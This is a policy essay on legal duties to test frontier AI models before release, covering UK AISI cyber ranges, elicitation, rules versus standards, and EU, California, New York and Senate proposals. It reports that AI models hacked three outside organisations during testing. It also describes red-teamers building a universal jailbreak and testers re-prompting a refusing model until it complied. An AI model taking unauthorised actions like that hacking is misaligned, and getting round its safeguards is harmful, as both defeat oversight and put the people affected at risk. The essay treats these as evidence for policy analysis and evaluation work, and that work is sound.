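# A Legal Duty to Test Frontier AI Models Before Release: What Can Be Fixed in Rules

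## What a dangerous-capability test is

A dangerous-capability test is a structured trial of whether an AI model can cause grave harm or help a person cause it. The tests usually cover cyberattacks and biological weapons. Developers of the most capable models run them before release, and government bodies in the UK and the United States run their own. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. US states such as California have passed their own frontier-model laws. How much of a testing duty lawmakers can set out in advance depends a good deal on how the tests work in practice.

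Frontier models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. A single model can write software, explain a tax form and plan a chemical synthesis. Legislators have defined frontier models using the computing power that goes into training, the developer's revenue, and measured capability.

A developer has to find out what a model can do after training it, because the developer does not program these abilities in one by one. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts a huge body of text well, and further rounds reward it for completing exercises. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why the design of such a system is a poor guide to its behaviour. Its makers deliberately leave its uses open, so there is no single job to check it against. The same input can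 also produce different outputs, which makes it hard to trace the effect of a choice about training data or model design. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues argue for studying the system's behaviour in realistic settings instead.

Dangerous-capability tests take four main forms. With a question set, testers ask the model fixed questions, on virology for instance, and compare its answers with an answer key. In an agent task, they give the model tools and a goal inside a sealed-off computer environment and check whether it reaches the goal. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand for harmful output that a fixed script would miss. An uplift trial measures how much the model helps people perform a task, typically by comparing a group that has access to the model with a group that has only ordinary sources.

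Results from one kind of test do not carry over to another. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, says that AI systems outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been out of their reach. Only the second finding is about what a person could do with the model, and such evidence is scarcer. As of December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI accounted for how humans and the system interact, according to Weidinger and colleagues.

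### One test from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, first tested their hacking ability through simple chat-based probing. It then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. These are easy to score, but Ghanem (2025), in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, said they lack realism, complexity, and a defender watching the network. A real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with vulnerabilities that experts have arranged into a chain of attack.

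One of these ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with 4 subnets (separate segments) and about 20 machines, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The attack takes 32 steps, from first surveying the network to fully controlling it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

AISI gives the model access to the network and directs it to attack, so the test does not cover breaking in. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) describes the rest of the set-up. The model works through a command line and the programming language Python. It can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words in which language models process text. When the record of its work grows too long to handle at once, the model writes a summary that replaces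 the earlier part. It learns whether it has completed the whole task but gets no signal of partial progress.

Software automatically records which of the 32 steps the model has reached. AISI repeats the test, usually ten times for the leading models, because a model that fails on one run may succeed on the next. It reports how many runs completed all 32 steps and the average number of steps completed. Building the range is expensive, but running the test costs little. A full run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, two models from the US developer Anthropic, so ten runs cost less than $1,000.

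In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this model, also from Anthropic, was the first to complete the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

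Ten runs are a small sample. Three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. If the two checkpoints were equally good and nine of their twenty runs succeeded, the newer one would have six or more of those successes by luck almost one time in five. The evidence that it really was stronger comes partly from AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first checkpoint never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

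Successes and failures on a range also need careful interpretation. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded from the April result only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. Whether it could attack a well-defended network remained unknown. The failure on "Cooling Tower" supported even less of a conclusion, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range and its skill with industrial controls was never tested.

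### Elicitation

Prompts, tools, computing time and further training can all raise a model's score. Testers use "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and "under-elicitation" for a result below what the model can do. For example, AISI limits each attempt at its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over the years. Under that limit, GPT-5.5, a model from the US developer OpenAI, solved five of the six longest ones every time but was less reliable on the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time too.

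Mythos Preview was still making progress on "The Last Ones" when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so 3 in 10 is better read as a lower bound on what it could do. McFadyen and colleagues say they too sought only a lower bound in their experiments, and deliberately used simple, general techniques.

Anyone drafting a law would face a trade-off between comparing models fairly and measuring what each one can do. A fixed set-up allows a fair comparison between this year's model and last year's, but it tends to understate the newer one's abilities, because newer models generally make better use of a large budget. If testers tune the set-up to each model, they get closer to measuring what it can do, but they lose the fair comparison.

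### Measuring a capability and measuring a safeguard

The public version of a frontier model normally comes with safeguards. Its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, filters block suspicious exchanges, and staff can ban users. Test scores for that version do not distinguish refusal from inability, because a model that refuses a task and a model that cannot do it both score zero. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused hacking tasks when AISI tested it, so the testers asked again until it complied. If they had stopped at the first refusal, they would have recorded the model as unable to do the task.

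For this reason, testers often ask the developer for a safeguards-off version, with the refusals and filters reduced or removed. AISI used such versions on its hardest range so far, "Zero Energy", a simulated research company with stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route of attack. The models had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Because the safeguards were off, these results do not predict what a member of the public could get from either model.

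The testers had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a router configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models still had no login credentials, and AISI stands by the result. But a specialist government team, working with a security company and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made this error in its flagship test. A statute that prescribed the range as built would have made the error part of the legally required test.

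A safeguard test instead measures how much work it takes to get round a model's safeguards. AISI ran both kinds of test on GPT-5.5. The model passed 71.4% of expert-level hacking tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute's red-teamers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a general way past the model's safety rules. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged for the trial, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its protections several times, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked because of a configuration problem.

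Neither figure can replace the other. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to offer to the public than a middling one with weak safeguards. Safeguards matter much less for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can often remove the safeguards. The safeguards-off result is then close to the capability the public gets.

### What a law could fix

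A legal duty to test can settle three separate things. It can require the act of testing and stop there:

*Before releasing a frontier model, its developer shall test whether the model can carry out or assist a serious cyberattack.*

Whether the developer ran a test is easy to establish. Whether the test was any good is a different matter, and a single cheap run of a question set might satisfy these words. A law can go further and lay down the method:

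*The developer shall run a safeguards-off version of the model ten times on a simulated corporate network of at least 20 machines, with a budget of 100 million tokens for each run.*

This is a rule in the strict sense, a command whose content lawmakers settle before anyone acts on it, where an open-ended standard such as "take reasonable care" gets its content when someone applies it. The clause describes "The Last Ones" fairly well. It would also have started to age at once: when AISI published its April results, it warned that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models. The remaining step is a pass mark, a result that the law makes a condition of release:

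*No developer shall release a model that completes the simulated attack in more than two of ten runs.*

Mythos Preview would have failed in April. GPT-5.5 would have passed with the 2 in 10 that Digital Watch reported, but failed with the 3 in 10 that AISI gave in May. The clause also doesn't account for safeguards, so it would keep a model off the market even if nobody could make the public version behave dangerously.

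Two further questions arise however a legislature settles those three. One is who must test. The developer knows the model best and has the most to lose from a bad result, so a law might bring in an external evaluator, a person or body outside the company:

*An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer shall carry out the tests.*

The other is when:

*The developer shall complete the tests at least 30 days before public release, and before its own staff put the model to use.*

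The date of a test determines which version of a model the testers examine. Mythos Preview completed 3 attempts at one checkpoint and 6 at a later one. A developer that tested the earlier checkpoint and released the later one would have complied with the 30-day clause, even though its test result no longer described the released model.

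## What makes a legal duty a fixed rule

A ban on driving faster than 90 km/h is a rule. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is an open-ended standard: a driver cannot look up what is unreasonable on a wet road at night, and learns it for certain only if a court decides. What separates the two, as the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), is timing: lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a judge or regulator settles that of an open-ended standard afterwards. (Kaplow writes simply "standard", but engineers use that word for published technical specifications.)

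Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, repeats that how detailed a law is and whether it is a rule or a standard are separate questions. A statute could list three pages of factors for a court to weigh in deciding whether a developer tested its model adequately and still be an open-ended standard. The nine-word provision "No developer shall release a model before testing it" is a rule. To judge whether a long, technical AI law sets a rule, a reader therefore has to ask whether developers could tell from it, before release, what they must do.

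### The cost of writing a rule

Kaplow compares rules and standards by who has to work out what the law requires, and how often. To write a rule, a regulator has to investigate in advance which conduct is worth requiring. That is expensive, but afterwards everyone can easily look up the answer. An open-ended standard costs little to write, but each person subject to it and each court that applies it then has to work out what it demands. A rule is therefore the better choice when similar situations recur often, as with speed limits, because the regulator investigates once and thousands of people use the result.

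Frontier models are a much less frequent event. To see how much this matters, suppose that developers release 30 of them a year, or 300 in ten years. All the dollar figures that follow are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, and none is an estimate of real costs:

- A prescribed method, meaning a test procedure that the law lays down, costs $5 million to write. Applying it costs developer and regulator together $50,000 per release, mostly for checking that the developer followed the steps.
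- An open-ended standard, "test with reasonable care", costs $1 million to write and $150,000 per release to apply, because lawyers and engineers on both sides have to argue about what was reasonable.
- A bare duty to test, with nothing on method, costs $200,000 to write and $10,000 per release to check.

These figures leave out the cost of running the tests. Over ten years they give the following totals.

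| Legal text | Writing | Applying to 300 releases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed method, written once | $5 million | $15 million | $20 million |
| Prescribed method, rewritten every six months | $100 million | $15 million | $115 million |
| Open-ended standard, written once | $1 million | $45 million | $46 million |
| Bare duty to test, written once | $0.2 million | $3 million | $3.2 million |
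| Bare duty to test, rewritten every six months | $4 million | $3 million | $7 million |

The prescribed method costs less than half as much as the open-ended standard if it lasts ten years, but two and a half times as much if the regulator has to rewrite it every six months. The two cost about the same when each version lasts about 20 months. With six versions in the decade, the method is slightly cheaper, at $45 million, and with seven it is more expensive. More releases would make the method cheaper relative to the standard. A method with a six-month life would break even at 99 releases a year, more than three times the number assumed here.

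A bare duty to test largely avoids both problems. Because it is cheap to write, rewriting it every six months adds less than $4 million over the decade, compared with $95 million for the prescribed method. It would also rarely need rewriting, since it names no technique that could go out of date. But it requires only that a test take place, so a legislature that cares about the quality of the test must also pay for a prescribed method or an open-ended standard.

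The example leaves out the harm that the law is meant to prevent, which could outweigh everything in the table. If a serious accident would cost $10 billion, and a frequently updated method reduced the chance of one over the decade by one percentage point, that reduction would be worth $100 million. This is more than the extra $69 million that the method costs compared with the open-ended standard. The cost argument therefore puts the burden of proof on those who favor detailed rules, but it doesn't rule such rules out. The case for them depends largely on how much danger a prescribed test would catch.

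Kaplow also argues that rules can improve compliance, because people are more likely to do what the law requires if they can easily find out what that is before they act. Under an open-ended standard, a developer has to guess what a court will later think of its testing. Court decisions can gradually make such a standard more precise, because the next developer can read what a judge held to be unreasonable, but 30 releases a year will produce few lawsuits. A judgment about an open-weight model may also come too late to help, since nobody can recall the copies that users have downloaded.

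Because their content is fixed in advance, rules prohibit some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct, a weakness lawyers call over- and under-inclusiveness. For example, a limit of two successes in ten simulated attacks would block well-guarded models and allow the release of a model that is poor at that attack but excellent at others.

### Regulating the plan, the steps or the result

Lawmakers have to choose what a command should govern, as well as when it gets its content. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort regulation by the stage of a firm's work it governs. Technology-based regulation governs the acting stage and specifies equipment to use or steps to follow. Performance-based regulation governs the output and specifies results the firm must reach or avoid. Management-based regulation governs planning and requires the firm to analyse its own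 risks and write its own procedures for controlling them.

American meat inspection shows why a regulator might choose the management-based kind. Inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, a method called "poke and sniff", which is poor at detecting bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued regulations requiring meat and poultry plants to analyse the hazards at every stage of processing, identify the points where they could control them, and set a limit for each point. The plant chooses the limits itself, monitors them, keeps records, and specifies what it will do if a reading exceeds a limit. It does not need advance approval for its plan, but inspectors can review the plan and records and take their own samples. A plant that ships contaminated food breaks the regulation even if its plan is in order.

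In a law on frontier models, a prescribed method is technology-based, because it specifies which steps the developer must take. A pass mark comes closest to performance-based regulation, but it does not fit the category exactly, because society wants to avoid real attacks and a score on a simulated network is only a proxy for them.

A bare duty to test is a simple form of management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer count laws that make firms collect and disclose information as an elementary form of it when the purpose is to make managers more aware of the harm their firm may cause. A duty to test works in much the same way. Full management-based regulation would also require the developer to write down what it will do about a bad result.

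Coglianese and Lazer find management-based regulation most useful where firms differ widely and the results are hard to monitor. The results are clearly hard to monitor in frontier AI, because a regulator cannot track the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened. It is less clear that developers differ widely. They are few and build similar products, although a company that publishes its model's parameters needs different controls from one that keeps the model on its own servers. The comparison with meat is also limited, because a food inspector can measure the bacteria in a sausage to find out whether the plant's plan is working, whereas an AI regulator can repeat the developer's tests, but those don't measure the danger directly.

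Coglianese and Lazer also acknowledge that it is often unclear what "good management" is, so Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards applies here too. A duty to have a written testing plan is a rule, which an official can check quickly, while a duty to have an "adequate" testing plan is an open-ended standard. The other two types of duty can also be rules or standards. A duty to use methods that reflect the state of the art governs the steps a developer takes, and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk governs the result, but both are open-ended standards.

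### Starting from principles

If detailed rules age quickly and rules with little detail leave much undecided, a legislature could begin with broad duties and add detail later. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose this for frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules*. By "principles" they mean open-ended standards, such as a requirement that frontier systems "should be safe and secure", while their example of a rule is a requirement to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities under a particular protocol. They treat principles and rules as ends of a spectrum and expect the right point to differ between requirements and change over time. They ask how specific each requirement should be at most and who should specify it, and they apply these questions to nine safety practices, including model evaluation.

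"From Principles to Rules" recommends that policymakers first require developers to follow high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely supervise how developers do so, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. Over time, the law should probably become more rule-based. The paper accepts that lawmakers could write some requirements as rules from the start, and a bare duty to test looks like a good candidate.

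Schuett and colleagues base this view on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are still new. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve these practices, but that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Regulators are assumed to have limited expertise and access to information, and to be better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The last assumption is that developers can cope with some legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues say that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable for anyone who contests these assumptions.

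The assumptions about developers' incentives and regulators' expertise are in tension, because a principle leaves the developer to decide, at least at first, what it requires. If the developer has reasons to decide wrongly and the regulator knows too little to notice, the principle achieves nothing. The proposal therefore includes close supervision, and a legislature that enacted the principle without funding the supervisors would adopt something much weaker. Expertise in government has grown in places. AISI now builds demanding tests of its own, but it is a testing body and not a regulator.

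Critics of broad duties think vagueness favours the regulated firm from the start. The developer has the test records and employs the people who understand them, while a regulator who brings a case must show that the testing was unreasonable. Courts often judge what is reasonable partly by what similar firms do, so when there are only a few firms, those firms largely set the standard for each other. Schuett and colleagues concede that principles cost more to enforce. Principles-based regulation has had a long trial in finance. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, cites the legal scholar Julia Black on its rise there and its retreat after the financial crisis.

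Sarkar's own experiment concerns "compliance theatre", in which a firm produces the right phrases and changes nothing else. He had a large language model judge whether cryptoasset advertisements complied with two principles of the UK's financial regulator. Under the duty to "deliver good outcomes" for customers, the model judged 74% of ordinary texts correctly. Its accuracy fell to 27% when the non-compliant texts contained added reassurances such as "Client can absorb a total loss".

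Under the other principle, that promotions be "fair, clear and not misleading", accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%, so vague wording did not always make the judge easy to fool. A simple keyword counter, the closest thing in the experiment to a checklist, misjudged every doctored text under that principle, as the experiment's design ensured. That result counts against crude rules as much as against principles. The evidence is thin because there were only 28 doctored texts, Sarkar alone drew up the labels, and a human official might not be fooled by the same phrases.

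The critics' argument about enforcement seems sound even without this experiment, but it does not show that a detailed rule would do better, because a developer can also comply fully with a prescribed test that no longer detects anything. The argument does give a legislature reason to write rules for whatever it can already define well and to keep the duty open-ended for the rest.

### A test of fixity

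The discussion so far suggests four questions for deciding whether lawmakers can fix a particular duty as a rule:

- Can a developer tell whether the duty applies to it, and from what moment?
- Can it tell what it has to do?
- Can an outsider check whether it did so, without weighing what was reasonable?
- Will the content still make sense when lawmakers next revise it?

The first three follow from the definition of a rule, and the last from the effort of rewriting one. How long a rule's content has to last depends on the kind of document it is in. A legislature may not return to a statute for a decade, while an agency can update a technical annex much sooner. A test procedure might therefore go out of date too quickly for a statute but still be suitable for an annex.

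A duty to test a frontier model for serious cyberattack capability before release works well as a fixed rule if the law defines "frontier model", "release" and "serious cyberattack". Compliance is easy to check because the developer either has a record of a test or does not, and the duty should still make sense in ten years. The clause that requires ten runs on a simulated network of at least 20 machines is even clearer about what the developer must do, but it is not durable. The requirement that looks most definite, a limit of two successes in ten runs, is harder to check than it seems because luck has such a large effect on the result of ten runs.

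### The Senate's duty of care

In September 2026, US senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a law that would sit near the open-ended end of the spectrum. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, published on 11 September, reports that the proposal would create a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe, and to let companies challenge those decisions in federal court.

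A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test the products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". Both reports rely on unnamed Senate aides and a lobbyist, and the text was still changing.

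On that account, the duty of care does badly on most of the four questions. A developer cannot tell from "the most advanced capabilities" whether the law covers its model, although a threshold for computing power or revenue could fix that. Nor can it tell what "reasonable steps" requires, which might be a week of testing or six months, with or without tests of a version that has its safeguards turned off. For the same reason, an outsider could not check compliance without judging what is reasonable. If auditors found that a model could attack a corporate network, for example, the developer could reply that its filters were a reasonable response. The duty does very well on durability, because "reasonable" can cover any new test method without an amendment.

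The power to block a release would meet one objection to open-ended standards, because an official would apply the standard before the model came out rather than after an accident. The developer would still not know in advance what the official would accept. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as the use of a model to design biological weapons. If a state already had a definite testing duty for one of those risks, Congress could end up replacing a fixed rule with an open-ended standard.

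The negotiations do not appear to have produced a bill. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce one as early as the following week. In mid-September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* still listed it among the bills that lawmakers had yet to introduce formally, and described it as a revision of one that Thune and Klobuchar first put forward in 2023. The survey of frontier-safety bills in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), dated 18 November, covers the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require independent audits and continuing safety assessments, but does not mention the senators' bill.

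Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, including 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In January, Thune will therefore lose control of the Senate's agenda, and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, has her own framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. President Trump, who remains in office, suggested in September that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI.

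If the duty of care returns, its drafters could make part of it a fixed rule without defining "reasonable". Klobuchar said in September that her aims included "requiring developers to work with government experts to verify and test models". A clause could require every developer above a stated computing threshold to test for named dangers before release and send the results to the commerce secretary within a fixed number of days. An official could check compliance from the records, though whether the developer had done enough would remain open to argument under the duty of care.

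## Requiring that tests be carried out

A legislature that wanted to fix as little as possible in rules could require developers only to test each frontier model for named dangers and record the results. None of the three main laws on frontier models does exactly this. The EU AI Act requires testing but adds an open-ended standard for its quality. California and New York require developers to publish a plan, follow it and disclose results, but do not require testing.

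| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training computation | Above 10^25 operations (a presumption) | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Orders a test? | Yes | Only through the developer's own plan | Only through the developer's own plan |
| Who sees results | The EU's AI Office | The public, in summary | The public, in summary |
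| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

### The European duty

Article 55(1) covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. Their developers must "perform model evaluation" using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. A developer is plainly in breach if it has done no evaluation, has never tested its model adversarially, or has not documented that testing. But the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has to judge whether a protocol reflects the state of the art, and a court may eventually have to decide the same question.

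The Safety and Security chapter of the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. The Code is voluntary, but Article 55(2) lets developers rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard replaces it. Developers who do not sign must show compliance by other adequate means. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, while X signed only the Safety and Security chapter and Meta signed nothing. Meta therefore has the same legal duty as Google to test a systemic-risk model and differs only in how it proves compliance. A signatory that departs from the Code does not automatically break the Act, but it loses its easiest way to show that it complied.

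For a year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking Article 55. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, so it has a strong reason to comply with the duty to test even where that duty specifies little.

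The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set of requests covered model safety and security, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. Such requests come before formal proceedings, and if the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself. By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

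A definite duty to test and document lets officials demand the test record before they have settled any argument about the state of the art. Interpreting the record is harder than requesting it. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office when enforcement began.

### Plans and disclosure in California and New York

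California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. One is how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Broadly, this means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

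Nothing in that list requires the developer to test. Testing becomes compulsory only if the developer commits to it in its framework, because the law then requires it to follow through. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. It may lawfully report that none took part. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold only has to publish basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

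California's legislators chose this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten governance principles, including safety and accountability, and found that it aligned with them only partly or vaguely. It does not resolve whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

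New York's final text is close to California's. SB 53 requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. Under New York's wording, an official could more easily object to a two-line testing plan, although "in detail" is open-ended.

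New York had nearly adopted something closer to a duty to test. The earlier text required developers to describe in detail their procedures for testing whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. They also had to record specific tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the amendment that replaced it, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought New York's law closer to California's but removed the record-keeping rule.

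If a law requires a developer to follow its own plan, a vague plan makes the duty vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were not required in that case. The dispute was about safeguards, but a vague promise to test would cause the same problem. A developer under such a law also has a reason to promise little, since the attorney general can enforce each specific commitment.

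President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also required companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report the results of red-team tests to the federal government. Until officials issued guidance on testing, companies had to report only the results of relevant tests they had run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department finalised its proposed detailed reporting rule.

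Laws that require disclosure without testing can also reward developers for not looking for dangers. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. One tests thoroughly, finds that its model can help design a pathogen, and has to publish a summary of that finding. The other promises only a light assessment, finds nothing, and publishes that. The careful developer gets the bad publicity. A duty to test reduces this disadvantage because both developers must at least run tests, but it does not remove it as long as each developer decides how thoroughly to test.

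### The argument for fixing this part

The case for writing the bare duty into law as a rule rests on four premises:

1. Whether a developer carried out a test is a definite fact.
2. The duty does not age when test methods change.
3. Testing produces information that nobody else has.
4. Responsible developers already test, so the duty costs them little.

If all four hold, a legislature gains useful information at low cost and has no reason to wait for the science of testing to settle.

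How definite the duty is depends on how the law defines a few terms. It has to name the dangers, because "test the model for risks" would let a developer choose whichever risk is easiest to rule out. It also has to define what counts as a new model. SB 53 covers new models and "substantially modified" versions of old ones, but leaves developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

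A duty to test will stay current longer than any test procedure, but its scope can still go out of date. A computing threshold that captured only the leading models in 2025 may later capture ordinary ones, or miss a capable model that took little computation to train. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, considering whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. The list of dangers also needs regular review.

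Testing provides otherwise unavailable information mainly before release, because only the developer controls the unreleased model and the version without safeguards. Outsiders can test a public model after release, but usually only with its safeguards on, and for an open-weight model testing at that point is too late. The company can use the results of a required test to decide what to do, but a government can use them only if the law also gives officials access.

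The premise about existing practice is true of some developers. The findings of California's SB 53 state that the major companies had already established frameworks voluntarily but that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. The summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, out of seven companies, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The duty would therefore add little burden for the leading companies and would mostly affect the others, which are the reason to have a law. It would also stop the leaders from quietly dropping testing when competition increases.

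Testing can itself cause harm, which the four premises leave out. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, as AP reported. A law that makes an inexperienced company run hacking tests could cause similar accidents. Leading developers run such tests anyway, so this risk isn't a reason to reject the duty, but the law should require developers to isolate dangerous tests. Even a minimal duty to test may therefore need one instruction about method.

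### A developer that runs one easy quiz

A developer that wants to comply with as little effort as possible could give the public version of its model 50 virology questions, once, with no tools. Suppose the model knows the answers to 45, and so would score 90% with its safeguards off, but the safeguards make it refuse 30 of the questions. If the refusals are spread evenly, it answers 18 correctly and scores 36%. Human experts average 60% on the same questions, so the developer reports that the model performed well below expert level and showed no dangerous biological capability.

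If the law requires only that developers test for biological danger, this developer has complied, because it has run a test and has a record of the date and score.

It may well have complied in California too, if its framework promised only a question set. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The score is accurate, so the attorney general would have to show that the developer's conclusion was unreasonable to draw from a test on which the model mostly refused to answer.

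The developer does worse in New York, where its plan has to be detailed and officials will review it. The state's new Center for AI Responsibility and Research will help them review the frameworks that companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Under Article 55 the developer is clearly in breach, because putting a fixed list of questions to the model once is not adversarial testing. If it added an afternoon of half-hearted red-teaming, the AI Office would have to argue that the testing was not good enough to count as "state of the art".

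Lawyers and regulators would call the quiz hollow compliance, because the developer does what the text requires but defeats its purpose. The quiz also gives false assurance when people read the clean result and conclude that the model is safer than it is. Suppose that officials initially put the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%, and that neither of two tests ever raises a false alarm. After a clean result, a good test that catches 80% of dangerous models would justify lowering the estimate to about 5%, while a quiz that catches 10% would justify lowering it only to about 18%. If the report contains only the phrase "no dangerous capability found", a reader cannot tell which test was used and may put the risk at 5% when the result supports only 18%.

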